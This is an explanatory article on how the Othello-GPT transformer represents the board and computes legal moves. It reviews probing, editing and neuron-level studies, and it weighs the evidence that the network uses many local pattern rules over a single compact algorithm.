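# How Othello-playing transformers compute legal moves: the evidence for many local pattern rules

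## Othello, the network, and its internal record of the board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Its training data contain only lists of moves, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules, yet the move it scores highest is almost always legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to test whether a network trained to predict sequences only stores correlations between moves or forms a usable model of the process that produces the sequences. It has since become a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. Othello is useful for this because a short program can compute the right answer for every position, so researchers can check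 any claim about the network's internals against the truth.

### What makes a move legal

Two players, black and white, take turns on an 8 by 8 board. Letters A to H label the rows from top to bottom, and digits 0 to 7 label the columns from left to right. The game starts with black discs on D3 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E3, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's colour. The discs at the two ends flank the opposing discs between them, and the flanked discs in every such line flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

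A move list records where players placed discs, but the discs' current colours have to be worked out. In the opening E2, D2, C3, Black's disc on E2 flanks White's E3 against Black's E4, so E3 turns black. White replies on D2, which flanks D3 against D4, and D3 turns white. Black then plays C3, directly above D3 and in line with the black disc on E3, and D3 turns black again. D3 has changed colour twice, although neither player has played on it.

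Legality is easiest to state from the side of the player about to move, with each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty". For a square $s$ and a one-square step $d$ in one of the eight directions,

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\ \bigvee_{k \ge 1} \big[\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{theirs}(s+kd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(k+1)d)\big]$$

where any condition on a square off the board counts as false. In words: the square is empty, and in at least one direction one or more "theirs" discs come first and a "mine" disc follows.

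The square C0 will be the example throughout. A move there is legal if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. It is also legal if C0 is empty, D1 and E2 are both theirs and F3 is mine. This diagonal continues through G4 to H5, so it has four such patterns for C0, and any one of them makes the move legal regardless of the rest of the board. Each combination of an empty square, a run of "theirs" discs and a closing "mine" disc is a line pattern, and the whole board has about a thousand of them.

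### The network and its training

Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the four in the centre. Each token starts as an arbitrary vector of 512 numbers, and nothing in the input marks C4 as a neighbour of B4. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7 here, and about 25 million parameters. At every point in a game it outputs a score for each possible next move, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the score of the move that came next in the game record.

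Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million synthetic games of legal but otherwise random moves. They also trained a version on about 140,000 games from championship play, where moves reflect strategy. The random version is the one that later neuron studies took apart, and the randomness matters for what it has to learn. Suppose a position has $n$ legal moves and the game picks one of them at random. If the network gives move $m$ the probability $p(m)$, its expected loss is

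$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} \log p(m).$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives each of the $n$ legal moves a probability of $1/n$. Any probability placed on an illegal move leaves less for the legal ones, and because the logarithm is concave, an equal split maximizes the sum of their log probabilities. Knowing which moves are strategically better cannot lower the loss further.

This argument holds only if every legal move is equally likely at every turn. Li and colleagues describe their games as uniform samples of the leaves of the game tree, which, taken literally, would favour moves with many continuations. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda instead describes a uniform choice at each turn, and the network's output fits his description. In the games he looked at, the log probabilities of legal moves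 clustered tightly around −2, or roughly one chance in seven, while those of illegal moves were near −11.

On games held out from training, the network's top-scoring move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training and 5.17% for the championship version. Li and colleagues also retrained the network without any game that opened on C4, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the ordinary test games rose only to 0.02%, so memory of whole games cannot explain the low error rate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on how to judge probe scores, rechecked the released network and found 34 illegal top moves in 58,992 positions, a slightly higher rate of 0.06%. The rate rises to 1.33% just after a pass, which the input does not mark.

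### How a prediction moves through the layers

For each move in the list the network keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it in two stages. If $x$ is the stream entering a layer, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The eight attention heads, $\text{Att}_h$, bring in information from the streams of earlier moves, and no other component carries information between streams. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each stream separately, with 2,048 neurons per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a fixed curve that squashes negative sums towards zero. It then scales its own output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Neurons are labelled by layer and number, so L5N1393 is neuron 1393 in layer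 5. After layer 7, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the raw scores for the moves, which softmax converts to probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, any linear function of it splits exactly into contributions from each head, each neuron and the original token. A linear probe is one such function. It is a classifier trained on many positions to predict a given fact from the stream, such as whether D1 is theirs. The probe's weights for each answer define a direction in the 512-dimensional space.

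A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses a neuron, researchers ablate it (replace its output with zero or its average) and measure how the predictions change. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and Nanda saw hints that other parts make up for a missing one. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does nothing.

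The neuron studies repeatedly use two scores, F1 and R-squared. F1 measures the accuracy of a yes-or-no detector by combining precision ($P$), the share of its positive results that are correct, and recall ($R$), the share of true cases it detects. It equals $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. R-squared measures how well a prediction matches the strength of a neuron's response. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the neuron's average.

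### The search for a board inside the network

Li and colleagues first used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not far below the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, did far better. Their error fell from 11.3% after the network's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, but stayed near 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network held a record of the board in a nonlinear form.

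They then edited this record by adjusting the stream with gradient descent, starting from a middle layer, until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They let the next layer run and repeated the adjustment, continuing up to the last layer. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ highest-scoring moves and counted both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as mistakes. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 mistakes, against 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored on the same altered boards. For boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59. The second result is stronger evidence because the network cannot have learned statistics about positions that never occur.

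The same edits show which squares matter for a given move. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li describes flipping each disc in the internal record, one at a time, and recording how far the probability of a chosen move fell. The squares that mattered held the opposing discs in the sandwich and the player's own disc at its far end, which are the parts of a line pattern. This result is consistent with either one general test or many separate ones.

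The nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer and can do some of the computing itself, so its success might be due as much to the probe as to the network. A single neuron, L5N1393, led Nanda to a way around this problem. It seemed to respond on black's turns when D1 was white and E2 black, and on white's turns when D1 was black and E2 white. For the player to move, both cases are the same, with D1 "theirs" and E2 "mine". A closer look at the neuron's input weights showed that C0 should also be empty, which gives the short pattern of the running example. Nanda concluded that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, and leaves its colour implicit.

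This also explains why the linear colour probes failed. If $m$ is $+1$ for a "mine" disc and $-1$ for "theirs", and $t$ is $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is, then the disc's colour is the product $m \cdot t$, which no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can equal. In the opening above, E4 stays black throughout, but its label alternates between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. Nanda guessed that Li's nonlinear probes had learned to multiply $m$ and $t$.

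The systematic test came in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty were right on 90.9% of squares at the earliest layer measured and on 99.6% at the best one, while linear probes for colour never passed 75%. Editing became simpler too. To turn a "theirs" disc into a "mine" disc, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the stream at each layer:

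$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}.$$

This edit left 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 2.72 without it. Pushing an occupied square in the "empty" direction left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit. The edit had to cover several layers to work, possibly because later layers still use the output of earlier ones.

Later work has supported this finding about the encoding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same advantage for the mine/theirs labels in a newly trained network, and some success even in a single-layer network. *How High Is 0.6?* addresses the concern that a probe could score well from where discs were placed, without any information about flips. The linear colour probe scores 74.5%, which is below the score available from placement alone. The linear mine/theirs probe scores 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the placement-only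 score and 100%, so the residual stream must carry the results of the flips.

Late in the game, the network sometimes identifies legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing, for each position, the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the top-scoring moves were all legal. The pattern appeared from about move 30 and became more common as the board filled. It persisted when they checked only the squares that make each legal move playable. They suspect that simpler cues are often enough near the end, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. But editing the internal board record still steered the predictions in these positions, with 0.11 mistakes on average against 1.99, so the network still uses the record even where it may also have other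 ways to find legal moves.

The findings above come from one small network and may not extend to others. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games, from GPT-2 to versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2 with about 7 billion parameters. With the full synthetic data, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves in a row, the models erred in roughly 3% to 6% of cases. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for linear maps from one model's internal vectors to another's, and found cosine similarities between 73% and 97% on the synthetic games.

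The first result is good evidence that the skill does not depend on one architecture. The second is weaker evidence that the models share an internal record of the board. The comparison did not test whether the state of a given square can be read from the vectors, and it used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose an illegal move about a quarter to a third of the time on synthetic games. Their vectors may be similar because they reflect something cruder than the board, such as how far the game has progressed.

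### Two steps without an explanation

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the account that most of the literature now shares, in which the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. Probes and edits establish that the record exists, but they leave open how the network computes it from the moves played and how it uses it to determine which moves are legal.

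A programmer would solve the first step with a loop that starts from the opening position and applies each move, with its flips, to the board left by the previous one. Othello-GPT cannot run that loop because it processes all the moves in parallel, and a head in a given layer can read only what earlier layers have written at earlier moves. Passing a finished board from each move to the next would take one layer per move, and the network has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It could still apply one general flipping procedure in some parallel form. Alternatively, it could use many local corrections, each tied to particular squares. If a certain move was just played and certain squares hold discs, a correction would shift the network's record of those discs towards "theirs". Some corrections would apply when they shouldn't, and others would have to outweigh them.

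For the second step it is possible to say quite exactly what a compact algorithm would be. Let $F_d(s)$ mean that a flippable line starts next to $s$ in direction $d$. Then

$$F_d(s) = \text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \big[\text{mine}(s+2d) \vee F_d(s+d)\big]$$

and a square is legal if it is empty and $F_d(s)$ holds for some direction. One short rule covers every square and every length of line, and it reuses its own results. On the example diagonal, the long pattern for C0 (D1 and E2 theirs, F3 mine) needs only the fact that D1 is theirs and the answer already computed for D1. A network that worked this way should contain signals for "a flippable line starts next to D1", which serve both D1 and C0, and much the same machinery should turn up at every square and in every direction.

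A collection of local rules would have no such shared signals. One neuron would respond when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Another neuron, unconnected to the first, would respond to the longer pattern, and both would raise the logit for C0. Some patterns might have several detectors, while others might have a poor one or none. The "bag of heuristics" hypothesis proposes that the network works this way, though people disagree about whether rules this accurate should be called heuristics.

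Repetition alone can't distinguish the two accounts, because a transformer has no built-in tendency to treat squares alike, and even a compact algorithm would need a separate copy of its check for each square. Ablation distinguishes them more clearly. Removing a shared signal at D1 should disturb the predictions for both D1 and C0, while removing a detector for one line through C0 should lower only C0's score, mainly on boards where that line is present.

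## How the network works out which squares are occupied and by whom

The board encoding records whether each square is empty and, if not, whose disc is on it. Occupancy is far easier to compute than ownership. Flips change a disc's colour but never remove it, so a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The network only has to detect whether the square's token appears in the move list so far. Ownership depends on every flip since the disc was placed.

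Much of the evidence on both computations comes from a 2024 project by Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* later extended. Two working notes from the project trace circuits (chains of heads and neurons that together compute one fact). Both notes use the same 50 test games and rely mainly on attribution, which splits a probe reading into the amounts that each head and neuron added. Attribution shows which components write a fact into the stream, but not how the predictions would change without them.

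### Empty and occupied squares

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* starts with the square B3, which a player fills on the 30th move of the first test game. The probe reading for "B3 is empty" is high before that move and low from then on. Most of this difference appears by the end of layer 0, and later layers sharpen it. The components that produce it at move 30 differ from those that produce it at later moves.

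When B3 is played, its token in the input is enough to show that the square is now occupied. One neuron in layer 0, L0N1442, responds to that token, and its output counts strongly against "B3 is empty". The neuron is active only when B3 is the latest move, however early or late in the game. L0N1198 does the same for B5.

To check whether every square had such a neuron, the note's author found, for each move in the first game, the neuron that contributed most to the "occupied" direction for the square just filled. Its contribution was more than 100 times the average size for the layer's neurons, and it contributed little at other moves. The same neurons matched the same squares in other games, 20 of which the author checked by hand. Each of the 60 playable squares appears to have one such move detector. It is less clear why the network has these detectors, because the token's own vector could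 have pointed in the "occupied" direction without them. The author guesses that the network stores the fact twice because it has spare capacity.

At later moves, attention heads have to bring the information forward. The amount a head adds at move $i$ along the "square $s$ is empty" direction is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j(s),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention it pays to move $j$, and $v_j(s)$ is what its fixed weights extract from the stream at move $j$ about square $s$. In layer 0, $v_j(s)$ is large only if $s$ is the square filled at move $j$. A head that attends to the previous move therefore marks the square filled on that move as occupied, whichever square it is. Head 2 in layer 0 does this for the previous move, and head 3 for the move before that.

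The note has only indirect evidence for moves further back. Two other heads in the layer attend to all earlier moves that are an odd number of steps back, and at least one attends to those that are an even number of steps back. Together these heads could cover the whole game, but the note does not trace the signal through them. This part of the computation still looks fairly general, because one head can serve every square.

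Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested the same idea causally in a different network, a six-layer model trained on a 6 by 6 board. Zhang replaced each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a wider substitute in which only a few features are active at once. In layer 0, some features indicated the latest move and others indicated that a certain square had not yet been played. When Zhang replaced the feature for the actual latest move with the feature for a different move, the total probability of moves that were legal only after the actual move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The probability of a move that was legal only after the replacement move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Switching off a "not yet played" feature at a single step cut the probability of playing that square from 40.5% to 21.4%. These tests cover only one game, but the effects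 are large and in the expected direction.

### A local rule for flipped discs

Much of the board can be labelled correctly from which squares are occupied and who placed each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* measured how much by training predictors on simple summaries of the move list, without computing any flips. A predictor given only the square and the move number correctly labelled 62% of squares as mine, theirs or empty, compared with 46% by chance. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66%, and adding whether each square had been played, by whom and how long ago raised it to 81%. Much of that accuracy came from empty squares. On occupied squares alone, the predictor with all this information was 65% accurate, so the network must use the results of flips for roughly a third of the discs to reach its near-perfect accuracy.

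The second working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one such result through the network. On the sixth move of the first test game, a player takes A4, at the top of the board. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs". Nearly all of the shift comes from layer 1's feed-forward block, and the largest share, about 37%, comes from a single neuron, L1N421.

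The neuron's output weights push B4, C4 and D4, the three squares directly below A4, towards "theirs". Its input comes largely from the A4 token, both directly and through A4's move detector, L0N260. This makes sense as a rule about flips, because any discs that A4 flips in the column below now belong to the player who just moved, and are therefore "theirs" from the point of view of the player who moves next.

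A4 can also flip discs along the top row or either diagonal and leave the column unchanged. The note's author looked for games in which B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after A4, and found 13 among the 50. In six of them one of the two squares was empty, and L1N421 stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron was active anyway. The rule that fits all 50 games is

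$$\text{latest}(\text{A4}) \wedge \neg\,\text{empty}(\text{B4}) \wedge \neg\,\text{empty}(\text{C4}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{B4, C4 and D4 are theirs.}$$

D4 needs no check because it is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. The rule therefore requires an unbroken column of discs but ignores their colours, even though the colours decide whether any discs flip. Ignoring colours works fairly well on these games. L1N421 was active in 44 of them, and B4 and C4 were both "theirs" in 37.

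The network uses two steps of inhibition to check whether B4 has been played. A layer 0 neuron, L0N377, is active when A4 is the latest move and nobody has yet played B4, and its output inhibits L1N421. If B4 was played earlier, heads 1, 4 and 5 in layer 0 carry a strong negative signal from that move to L0N377. This keeps L0N377 inactive, so L1N421 can activate. The heads' attention to earlier moves is roughly the same in every game, so the difference comes from the content they read, which is strongly negative only at the B4 move.

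The note's measurements show that this explanation is incomplete. The stream entering layer 1 pushed L1N421 up by 3.62 units in the first game, but by only 0.79 in a game where B4 was still empty. The feed-forward block of layer 0, which contains L0N377, accounts for 1.70 of the difference, but that layer's attention heads account for another 1.30 through a direct route that the author did not interpret. The author also did not trace how the network checks C4. In the one game where C4 was the empty square, L1N421 was inactive even though L0N377 was inactive too, so something else must have kept L1N421 off.

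Two other neurons in the same layer as L1N421 also do this job. L1N1845 and L1N865 together supply roughly another 30% of the block's effect on C4. Both are rarely active and shift the readings for several squares below A4 towards "theirs". The full chain from A4 through L1N421 to C4 explains 20% to 25% of the change in the reading for C4. The author conjectures that the network computes ownership by adding up very many rules of this kind.

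The rule does not apply when the same arrangement of discs appears elsewhere on the board. This alone is weak evidence against a compact algorithm, which would also need many copies. The missing colour check is stronger evidence, because a procedure that applied the rules of Othello would have to check that opposing discs fill the line and that a disc of the mover's colour ends it. L1N421 checks neither, and its output is sometimes wrong.

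### Misfires and later corrections

In the seven games where L1N421 misfires, it pushes nine squares that should read "mine" towards "theirs". The note follows each square through the layers and counts it as settled once the probe gives one label a probability above 0.8. One square is correctly settled after layer 1, five after layer 3 and three after layer 4. Until then, the readings are undecided or wrong. Later parts of the network evidently outweigh the mistake, though the note does not identify them.

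L1N421 cannot be the only source of these errors, because two of the nine squares already read "theirs" after layer 0, before the neuron has written anything. The note does not test whether the squares would settle sooner with L1N421 ablated, so the only evidence linking the misfires to the delays is that they occur together.

The back-and-forth also occurs outside this column. When the same linear probe is applied to every layer, the probability that a square is "theirs" often rises and falls several times between layers 0 and 4, in different games and at different stages of play. The probabilities mostly settle around layer 5. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in the same network, decodes the board there because accuracy is high.

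A sum of many fallible rules would produce swings like these. However, the probe behind these readings was fitted to layer 6. If earlier layers encode the board along slightly different directions, some of the swings could come from the probe rather than the network. Fitting a separate probe to each layer would help distinguish these two sources.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs on the board did not flip on the latest move, so rules for the latest flips are not enough to work out who owns them. That information has to come from earlier in the game. Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), based on his bachelor's thesis, proposes that attention heads copy it forward.

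Most heads in Othello-GPT attend either to moves by the player who just moved, an even number of steps back, or to moves by the player about to move, an odd number of steps back. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* had already described this split. Maar adds that the attention patterns hardly vary between games and usually give less weight to moves further back.

The split matters because a disc that keeps its colour still switches between "mine" and "theirs" at every turn. A head that attends an odd number of steps back therefore has to reverse the label, while one that attends an even number back has to keep it. With $c_j(s) = +1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs" at move $j$, the account can be written roughly as

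$$\hat{c}_i(s) = \operatorname{sign} \sum_{j<i} w_{ij}(s)\,(-1)^{i-j}\, c_j(s).$$

The weights $w_{ij}(s)$ are larger for recent moves and for moves on which $s$ flipped. The extra weight on flips is useful because a flip makes colour information from earlier moves out of date. The stream has a direction for "this square flipped on this move", and Maar found that this direction had the largest effect on the colour the heads wrote.

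In his worked example, D3 at position 19 of one game, attention restores the square's old colour and the feed-forward block applies the new flip. Entering layer 1, the stream had D3 as "theirs", although it was "mine" before the latest move's flips. D3 had flipped at position 16, which made it "theirs" at that point, but three turns later the same colour is labelled "mine". The attention heads gave position 16 the most weight and changed the reading to "mine". The latest move had flipped D3 again, and the feed-forward block of layer 1 changed the reading back to "theirs", which was correct after that flip.

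To measure how far copying explains what attention does, Maar reduced the stream to its average plus the directions for mine, theirs and flipped. He fed this reduced stream to the attention layers and compared probe readings of their output with those from the full stream. Over 64,000 games, ignoring empty squares, the readings agreed 81.8% of the time. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move position and square, and was still 76.8% with only the flipped direction.

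These figures measure agreement with the network's own attention output, not with the true board. The 97% is the best result from many combinations, and results varied a good deal between the edge and the middle of the board. Maar treats the circuit as a rough approximation and says the network does something more complicated.

Still, copying is closer to a general procedure than L1N421 is. It reverses labels the same way for any square, whatever line caused the flip, although different heads handle different regions of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* treats copying as a global mechanism outside its rule-based analysis. A network made up entirely of independent local rules would not need such a mechanism, so the bag-of-heuristics account fits the flips better than the step that carries ownership forward.

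The copying step also relies on unfinished records from earlier layers, so it can copy their errors. Weighting several past moves offers some protection. In the D3 example, the record at the previous move was wrong, but the older flip outweighed it.

### A failed test of flipping neurons

Besides copying, the network has to work out which discs the latest move flipped. In the D3 example, attribution pointed to one neuron, L1N1411. Its weights match a move on F5, G6 or H7 that flips a diagonal line of discs back to C2, where there is already a "theirs" disc. This looks like a cleaner flipping rule than L1N421's, because it includes the disc at the far end. Maar had seen similar patterns in other neurons' weights, and he tested whether such neurons could account for flips in general.

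He defined each rule by the "theirs" disc that closes the line, the direction of the line, and the number of "mine" discs to flip, from one to six. He counted a neuron as matching a rule if, over 10,000 games, its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it did not. Othello-GPT's activation function has a minimum of about −0.17, so a gap of that size suggests a positive response when the rule applies. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had many, especially in later layers.

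For each move, Maar then worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons that matched them, and replaced the outputs of all the other neurons in the layer with their averages. He checked whether this reduced layer gave the same answer as the original on the squares where the original had changed the reading for "flipped" or "not flipped". As a baseline, he replaced the outputs of all the neurons with their averages.

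Keeping the matched neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some active rule that the test left much of the layer intact. The improvement there is therefore weak evidence about the rules. Maar had expected the test to succeed and calls the result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He cautions that he tested only one family of rules, that his matching criterion could have been stricter, and that he checked the code thoroughly on only one example, L1N1411, where the method worked. He adds that a bug may have caused the failure.

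The test was also demanding, because if many fallible rules overlap, keeping only the rules that apply removes the neurons that suppress wrong answers. And it would not reliably detect a shortcut like L1N421's, since that neuron responds to occupied squares and not to a completed flip. In any case, activation alone is an imperfect guide to a neuron's role. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* examined the four neurons whose activity best indicated that G2 had flipped. Two wrote "G2 is theirs", but the other two had different effects related to G2.

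So the result is much stronger evidence against the idea that each flip has its own small set of neurons that can compute it alone than against the idea of many partial rules that work only in combination. The picture seems similar in Zhang's smaller network, where many of the layer-4 features that simple rules could not describe appeared to be involved in computing flips, though this was not tested causally.

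### Checking for a second record

All of this work reads the board through linear probes, which would be misleading if the network kept a second copy of the board elsewhere in the residual stream. Neurons that looked unrelated to the probe directions might then be using that copy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested for a second copy after layer 5. The test used a probe for each square, trained on 50,000 games, and these probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games.

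A probe with three labels distinguishes between them along two directions, such as the difference between "mine" and "theirs" and the difference between "mine" and "empty". Researchers removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe could have found a second linear copy of this information if one existed, but its accuracy was 33%, the same as random guessing among three labels.

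This is strong evidence that the state of each square has a single linear encoding at that point in the network. It also supports comparing a neuron's weights with the probe directions to find out which squares the neuron depends on. There could still be a copy that only a nonlinear probe could read, and earlier layers, where the record is still changing, could encode the squares differently.

*How High Is 0.6?* notes that a predictor using heuristics to approximate flips would do better than the 81% achieved without modelling flips, which would leave less of the network's accuracy to explain. L1N421's rule is one such heuristic, and it uses only the latest move and which squares earlier moves have filled. The near-perfect probe scores could therefore come from exact calculation of flips or from approximations that usually correct one another.

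## Neurons that detect a single playable line

By about layer 5, the residual stream encodes nearly the whole board. The network must still compute which empty squares have a flippable line next to them. A single neuron can detect one line pattern, because the pattern is a short list of conditions that must all hold. The neuron adds up the signals for these conditions and activates only if the total is high enough.

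### How one neuron can check a line

Take the short pattern for C0, in which C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Imagine a neuron that gives each condition a weight of 1 and has a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −2.5. If each bracket below is 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the neuron's input is

$$z = [\text{C0 empty}] + [\text{D1 theirs}] + [\text{E2 mine}] - 2.5.$$

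Othello-GPT's neurons apply the GELU function, $z\,\Phi(z)$, to this sum $z$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The output is close to $z$ for large positive sums and close to zero for large negative ones, and it dips slightly below zero for small negative sums.

| Conditions met | Input $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
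| 1 | −1.5 | −0.10 |
| 0 | −2.5 | −0.02 |

This number scales the neuron's output vector. If the vector points towards a higher logit for C0, the complete pattern raises C0's score and a near miss lowers it slightly. Without the curve, meeting two of the three conditions would raise C0's score two thirds as much as meeting all three, even though the move is just as illegal with two as with none. Larger weights separate the two cases more sharply. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by four gives an output of 1.95 for three conditions and −0.05 for two.

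Nanda found that the board probe's directions accounted for about 64% of the input weights of L5N1393, the real neuron behind this example, so the neuron also responds to something else in the residual stream. Nearly all of its high activations came on boards with the diagonal pattern, but its activation was negative on many other boards with the pattern, so a weak response is poor evidence that the pattern is absent. Nanda suspected that the activation also depends on a condition he had not identified. The neuron's output also slightly raised the logit for D1, which is odd because D1 is occupied whenever the pattern holds.

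A similar neuron appears in a separate network trained on a 6 by 6 board. The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) compares the neuron's weights with probe directions. The neuron's input weights favour an empty square on the edge of the board with a "theirs" disc next to it and a "mine" disc beyond that, and its output weights mark the empty square as legal. This evidence comes from the weights alone, but it suggests that such detectors are not peculiar to one training run.

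### How many line patterns there are

Suppose there are $d$ squares beyond a given square in some direction, up to and including the edge of the board. The run of "theirs" discs can be 1 to $d-1$ squares long, because the closing "mine" disc also takes up a square. The direction therefore has $d-1$ patterns, or none if $d$ is 0.

C0 has seven squares to its right, which give six patterns. The column below it and the diagonal through D1 have five squares each and give four patterns each. The column above it and the diagonal through B1 have two squares each and give one pattern each, for a total of 16. Only one pattern in each direction can hold at a time, because the run ends at the first disc that is not "theirs", so at most five of the 16 can hold on the same board.

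The same count for every square gives the following totals.

| Squares | Number | Patterns each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Other edge squares | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Whole board | 64 | | 1,036 |

The 76 patterns for the centre squares can never occur, since those squares are never empty. This leaves 960 patterns that can make a move legal.

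### Several patterns in one neuron

One neuron can in principle cover every pattern in a direction, so the network does not need 960 separate neurons. On the example diagonal, the line is playable if D1 is "theirs" and the first square after it that is not "theirs" is "mine" rather than empty.

A weighted sum can reproduce this if each square counts half as much as the one before. A "mine" disc on E2, F3, G4 or H5 adds 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 respectively, an empty square subtracts the same amount, and a "theirs" disc adds nothing. The first square that is not "theirs" then outweighs all the squares behind it, so the total is at least 1/8 when a "mine" disc closes the line and zero or less when none does. With large enough weights for "C0 empty" and "D1 theirs" and a suitable bias, the neuron's input is positive exactly when the diagonal makes C0 legal.

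The drawback is that the longest lines clear the threshold by the smallest margin, so if the board encoding is slightly noisy, a neuron built this way will fail on those lines first.

This method fails for two different directions. Suppose a neuron should respond when C0 is empty and either the diagonal (D1 theirs, E2 mine) or the row (C1 theirs, C2 mine) is complete. Now compare four boards that differ only in those four squares:

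- D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, with C1 and C2 empty.
- C1 is theirs and C2 is mine, with D1 and E2 empty.
- D1 is theirs and C2 is mine, with C1 and E2 empty.
- C1 is theirs and E2 is mine, with D1 and C2 empty.

C0 is legal on the first two boards and illegal on the last two, where neither line is complete. Together, the first two boards contain the same square states as the last two, so any weighted sum of those states has the same total over each pair. The sum therefore cannot be above a threshold on both legal boards and below it on both illegal ones. A neuron that accurately detects lines in two directions must use some input besides the board encoding, such as the output of earlier detectors, unless the mixed boards are too rare to affect its accuracy much.

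The 60 playable squares give 304 combinations of a square and a direction that have at least one pattern. One neuron per combination would be enough to check every line on the board. Othello-GPT's feed-forward blocks have 16,384 neurons, which is enough for these detectors and many duplicates.

### A census of pattern neurons

Lin and colleagues, whose 2024 project also traced L1N421, searched the network for detectors of this type. They treated each neuron as a classifier that is positive when its activation exceeds a threshold. They then used 60,000 board states to test how accurately each neuron detected the presence of at least one pattern from a chosen group. For 610 neurons, they found a group that the neuron detected with an F1 above 0.99. These neurons make up about 4% of the network's total, or roughly ten for each playable square.

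An F1 above 0.99 is a demanding standard. If a group of patterns appears on 600 of the 60,000 boards, a neuron that never responds is right 99% of the time, but its F1 is zero. To reach 0.99, a neuron can make only about 12 mistakes, counting both missed patterns and false alarms. The failed test of flipping neurons in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* gives little reason to doubt these detectors, because it used a much looser criterion and examined neurons with a different function.

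Lin and colleagues counted a neuron only if all the patterns in its group made the same move legal. This requirement excludes neurons that are active at every move, because no single move is always legal. At least one pattern is present whenever a player is about to move, so without the requirement, an always-active neuron would count as a perfect classifier for the group of all patterns, although it detects nothing.

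The filter also excludes the shared signals that a compact algorithm would use, because a signal that serves both D1 and C0 doesn't match any group of patterns for a single square. The census could therefore find the detectors that the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis predicts, but not these shared signals, which are the main alternative.

A neuron that detects one or two of the 16 patterns for C0 is much better evidence of local rules than one that detects all 16. Together, the 16 patterns mean "C0 is legal", a signal that any method has to produce somewhere near the output. The total of 610 includes neurons with pattern groups of different sizes, so it cannot show how many neurons detect only a few patterns.

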